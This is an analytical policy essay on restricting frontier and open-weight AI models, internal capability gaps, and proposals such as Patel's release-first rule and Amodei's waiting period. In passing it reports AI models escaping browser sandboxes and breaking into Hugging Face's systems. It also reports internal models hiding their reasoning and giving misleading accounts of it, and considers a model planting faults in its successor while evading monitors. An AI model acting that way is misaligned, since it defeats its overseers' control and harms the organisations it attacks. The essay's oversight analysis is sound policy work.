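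The proposal responds to a dispute about Kimi K3. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5 and considered several ways of restricting Chinese models. Moonshot denied the accusation. It is also doubtful that Fable contributed much, as Nathan Lambert has argued, because customers had been able to use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In a letter, 179 AI companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but wanted policies against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

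Just Security argues that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. Separating these complaints from safety decisions is useful because whether Moonshot copied Fable doesn't affect whether Kimi K3 can help someone attack a hospital, and an original model could be just as dangerous. Applying the same test to American and Chinese models would also make it harder to disguise protectionism as safety.

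The hardest part of the proposal is setting the pass mark, which it leaves to the regulator. If testers examine the most harmful version they can build of an open model, as Tse and colleagues recommend, many strong models may fail on cybersecurity, including some that defenders rely on. The regulator would then have to decide how much danger the benefits to defenders can justify.

### What export controls can't reach

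Export law treats published weights differently from private ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some closed models to the control list if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the exemption for any model whose weights had been "published", meaning made available to the public without limits on passing them on. A developer could therefore need a licence to send closed weights to one foreign company, but not to post them online for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

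Even without that exemption, US export controls could not have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3 in China, and they cannot stop a model from spreading once people everywhere have copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the supply of advanced chips, which a developer needs before it has any weights to publish. Another is the unpublished weights of American models, which a foreign company would have to steal or reproduce if it could not get them legally.

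A ban under other laws could reach further. MacCarthy wants the United States to outlaw open models that fail a safety review. Download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be used to enforce the ban. Critics reply that criminals would get the models elsewhere while law-abiding companies lost access to them. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and says a ban would at least make dangerous models hard for ordinary users to find.

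MacCarthy is probably right about casual misuse, since most people would have to rent a machine to run one of the largest open models. A ransomware gang could rent one abroad, as he acknowledges, which is why he wants the United States to cooperate with China. A ban would also hinder defenders. If it had covered GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could not have legally used that model to analyse the July break-in.

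American courts might limit such a ban, since publishing weights could count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is open but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a showing, and prove there that the law didn't protect the film. If weights are speech, a system that requires the government to go to court, as Anthropic's draft does, would be easier to defend than one that forbids publication until an agency approves it.

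China can block releases by its own developers more directly. In October it proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but wasn't doing so.

### The American advice of 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting the open weights then available. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if the danger grew. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the agency judged open models by their marginal risk.

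The case for some restriction is stronger than it was in 2024, when nobody could download a model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3. But the United States has less power to impose an effective one, because restricting American developers would achieve less on its own now that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

The government has followed part of the 2024 report's advice by monitoring open models. CAISI tests new ones and publishes estimates of how far they trail closed models. But officials haven't said what results would make them act, and the August framework appears to exempt open-weight models no matter how dangerous tests show them to be. The advice not to restrict open models was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but it doesn't justify a permanent exemption, because the government was supposed to reconsider as the evidence changed.

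### Blocking a discovery

In December 2026 the argument over restricting models extended to their discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

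On 5 December the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

There is a good case for keeping such findings private for a time. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but replacing a widely used encryption method means changing software and devices worldwide, which can take years. Publishing an attack before a replacement exists would help eavesdroppers and thieves first. However, the NSA has a conflict of interest in judging how long to wait. It protects American secrets but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may benefit from a weakness that everyone else needs fixed.

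A pause in research is harder to justify than a delay in publication. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause gives them time to catch up and delays the design of replacements for the weakened methods. Cryptographers also need outsiders to attack a new method before they can trust it, and a small team working with the NSA can't provide that scrutiny alone. The government could ask for time to prepare repairs before the details become public, while letting researchers outside that team work on replacements.

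## Is a withheld model safer if its developer goes on using it?

Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but does little to prevent harm from the model's own behaviour if the developer keeps using it. A model that the public can't use may still write its developer's code, run experiments and help train its successor. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. By November 2026, staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

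Much safety testing focuses on the risks of releasing a model rather than the risks of using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the customer. Unlike a car kept at the factory, an unreleased AI model can reach the outside world from its developer's servers. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

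### Measuring the gap

The internal–external gap is the difference in ability between the models a developer uses itself and those it has released. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index currently draws on 59 benchmarks and gives each of 264 models a single score. Like CAISI's scale, it uses item response theory.

Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and they overlap so little with the public ones that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

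METR's November report on Anthropic includes a chart of AECI scores for some unreleased models. In two cases, the unreleased model has the same date as a public one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts these two gaps at 1.6 to 1.7 points. Dividing by the recent pace of progress on the chart, 29 points a year, turns the gap into time:

1.65 points ÷ 29 points per year ≈ 0.057 years, or about three weeks

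Jacob Brinton, who also worked from METR's report, estimated in November that the gap averaged about 5 points. At the same pace, that is about two months.

The estimates can differ this much because they depend on which models one compares. dprkay assumes the models in each pair are versions of a single pretrained model, so one would expect them to be close. Comparing the best internal model on a given day with the best public model that day would be more useful for the safety question. That gap changes over time. If a developer finishes a model 8 points better than its public one and releases it three months later, the gap is 8 points for three months and then disappears, unless the company is already running an even better model internally.

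The conversion to months is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put growth in AECI since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that its other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If 29 points a year corresponds to 1.9 times, a 5-point gap could represent anywhere from six weeks to three and a half months.

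A gap in index points doesn't translate directly into a difference in danger. Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying advantage was that it could reliably escape a browser's sandbox when other models couldn't. A general index averages that skill with hundreds of others, so two models with similar scores can differ greatly in a dangerous skill. Outsiders also can't check the scores, because they don't have the internal models or most of the tests.

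More recent evidence suggests the gap persists. On 4 December Anthropic published charts that include three internal models, dated August, September and November. None had been released, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### Why restriction can widen it

A developer that withholds a model but uses it for research speeds up its own work without improving what the public has. If it also withholds the better model that results, the gap between its models and the public's grows again. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a spectrum, from routine help with code to models that build their successors without any human understanding how.

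METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this. Faster progress widens the gap even if the delay before release stays the same:

gap in points ≈ points gained per year × years between internal use and release

A three-month delay produces a gap of just under 4 points at a pace of 15 points a year, and just over 7 at a pace of 29. With a six-month delay, the gap at the faster pace exceeds 14 points.

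The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects release delays to lengthen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he points out that a public release requires filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and legal and publicity work. It also requires training for skills of little use in AI research, such as making slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model. Developers may also fear a political backlash if each release visibly threatens more jobs.

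Customers may matter less to the companies. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness says that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These figures come from an investor, not Anthropic, but they fit Patel's picture of a research company that also serves customers.

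The evidence that internal use is driving the acceleration is less settled. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace, could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of LessWrong posts, offers another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough then.

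That explanation is plausible, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the explanation is right, internal use contributes less to the gap than METR guessed. But a delay of the same length still matters more than it used to, because models now improve faster, whatever the cause.

### Patel's release-first rule

Patel proposes that no developer should be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days. His argument has four steps:

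1. Building a more capable successor is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model.
2. The problems a developer must solve to release the model safely are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with that work.
3. A model that is too risky for the public is therefore too risky to build its successor.
4. A period of public use would help developers find and correct faults, alert governments, and stop one company from pulling far ahead in secret, so the law should require it.

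Under the rule, a developer could still keep a model back for as long as it needed to build safeguards, and would never have to release one that it didn't use for AI research. The public version could have filters against weapons and hacking, and could even refuse to help with advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for such research only if Fable, its filtered counterpart, had also been available to the public.

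The first step is more a claim about where AI is heading than about the models of mid-2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model could do more harm by corrupting its successor's training than by making a subtle mistake in one customer's spreadsheet, because the corruption could affect everything the successor does.

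### Are the problems of release a subset?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is wrong as a general claim. Misuse by strangers and misbehaviour by the model are different dangers, and a model can pose either without the other. Two imaginary models illustrate this.

| Model | Released to the public | Used to build its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably does what its user asks, but has weak filters | Dangerous, because a stranger could get help with a weapon | Fairly safe, as long as trustworthy staff give the instructions |
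| Has strong filters, but pursues aims of its own | Safer, because the filters block most misuse by strangers | Dangerous, because it could plant faults in the next model |

The first model is a counterexample to Patel's conclusion, because its developer would be right to keep it from the public but could still reasonably use it for research. The second shows that safeguards good enough for release may not help inside the company.

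Whether Patel is right about a particular model therefore depends on why its developer is withholding it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because other people might use it to attack software. That reason is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage Anthropic's research. But the people who spoke to Axios in November said that the newest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. If a developer withholds a model for that reason, Patel's conclusion follows, because a company that can't control a model on a customer's task has no good reason to trust it with the next model's training data.

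Patel argues that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a biological weapon could not catch a group of AI agents tampering with training data. Tampering is probably harder to spot, since bad training data can look like any other data. But a developer can watch its own systems much more closely than it can watch customers. It can record everything, limit what each agent may change, and require a person to approve important steps. If the developer takes these precautions, a monitor that fails against millions of strangers trying new tricks might be adequate for a few hundred tasks set by staff.

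AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't need the subset claim. In this version, release is risky, but using a model to build its successor is riskier, so a developer should take the smaller risk first. This version is more persuasive, but it makes sense only if the developer learns something about the larger risk by taking the smaller one.

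### What 90 days in public would reveal

AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing, but doubted that a quiet period of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Public use should still provide some evidence, because it is enormous and varied and so can expose rare faults that a company's own tests miss. When Anthropic searched its test records this summer, it found break-ins to real systems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 runs would probably contain none, while a million would contain about 43.

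But customers would mostly use the model for things other than AI research. If a model behaves badly only when it has the chance to influence its successor, a billion conversations about recipes and tax returns won't reveal the problem. Patel's exception makes this worse, because a public model that refuses to do advanced AI research never shows how it would behave while doing it. The filters on the public version could also block actions that would have given warning.

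Public use would better inform people about what models can do. Governments, employers and software maintainers could prepare for abilities they had seen, rather than hearing about them months later. This part of Patel's argument holds even if the 90 days provide no information about the risks of building a successor.

A government that can block releases could also use the rule to stop a company's research. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so under the rule it could not have used the underlying model to build a successor until 7 September. The Commerce Department's order then kept the model offline until 1 July. If the days offline didn't count, the September date would be almost three weeks later. People who want slower development may welcome that delay, but officials could also use it against a company they dislike.

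### Waiting without releasing

Patel was amending a proposal Amodei had published two days earlier, on 30 November. Amodei wants a law barring developers from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for a time after its development. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. Neither the proposed law nor Anthropic's own rule requires the developer to release the model, during the wait or afterwards.

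To compare the three rules, suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and releases it on 2 March.

| Rule | The wait starts when | Length | The model can help build its successor from | If the developer never releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Training ends | 14 days | 15 January | Still 15 January |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training ends | 60 to 90 days at first | 2 March to 1 April | No change |
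| Patel's amendment | The public gets access | At least 90 days | 31 May | Never |

A waiting period gives staff time to test a model before it influences anything else, but they may not find a problem, and the company may not act on one they do find. None of the three rules would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models involved rather than using them to build others.

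The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much time such rules would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
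| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay to white-collar automation is longer than a single wait, presumably because several generations of models would each have to wait. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. If "significantly" meant 5 points on an index, a developer could use a series of models, each 4 points better than the last, without ever waiting. A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

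Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The difference between six weeks and a few days matters if the aim is to slow AI progress. But Anthropic said it mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks may have helped with that.

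Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, and thinks it would be best to pause that research and seek an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

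### Oversight without release

The main objection to Patel's rule is that it would release dangerous abilities outside the company in order to make research inside it safer. Even if a model is filtered and closed, attackers can probe it, competitors can copy its answers, and thieves can steal accounts. Patel would let developers finish their safeguards first, but his rule gives them a reason to hurry, because the sooner they finish the filters, the sooner the model could start work on its successor. Under Amodei's rule, finishing the filters early gains no research time.

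A rule barring developers from using their best model until the public had it would give them a strong reason to invest in safeguards early, whereas a company that never plans to release a model may neglect them. The rule would work best if an independent inspector judged whether the safeguards were ready. But an inspector with enough access to do that could also examine the internal model directly, which weakens the case for forcing its release.

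Embedded evaluators could tell governments and the public what a withheld model can do without giving anyone else the model. The evaluators could also watch it do AI research, which public users of a filtered version could not. METR embedded the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of the key evidence from the public. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Lawmakers could then read what METR saw, and rival developers would still not get the report unless somebody leaked it.

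Companies can also publish measurements of models they don't release. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He suggested that developers adopt common limits on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks.

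Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a limit based only on pretraining loss would have treated them as equal, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits. Publishing ability test results as well would reveal much more about the gap between developers' internal and public models, and would help outsiders prepare without giving them the model.

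Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A developer could easily avoid a law that regulates only releases by withholding the model and continuing to use it. Amodei accepts much of this in his proposals. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputes over how officials use that power, but he supports it because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks.

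Such a law also needs a way to decide which hidden models it covers. One option is the threshold in the Biden administration's export rule, 10²⁶ training operations. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that in a single training run. A law with that threshold could miss such models. A law based on what models can do would cover them, but only the developer can test a model before release, so inspectors would need the right to run their own tests.
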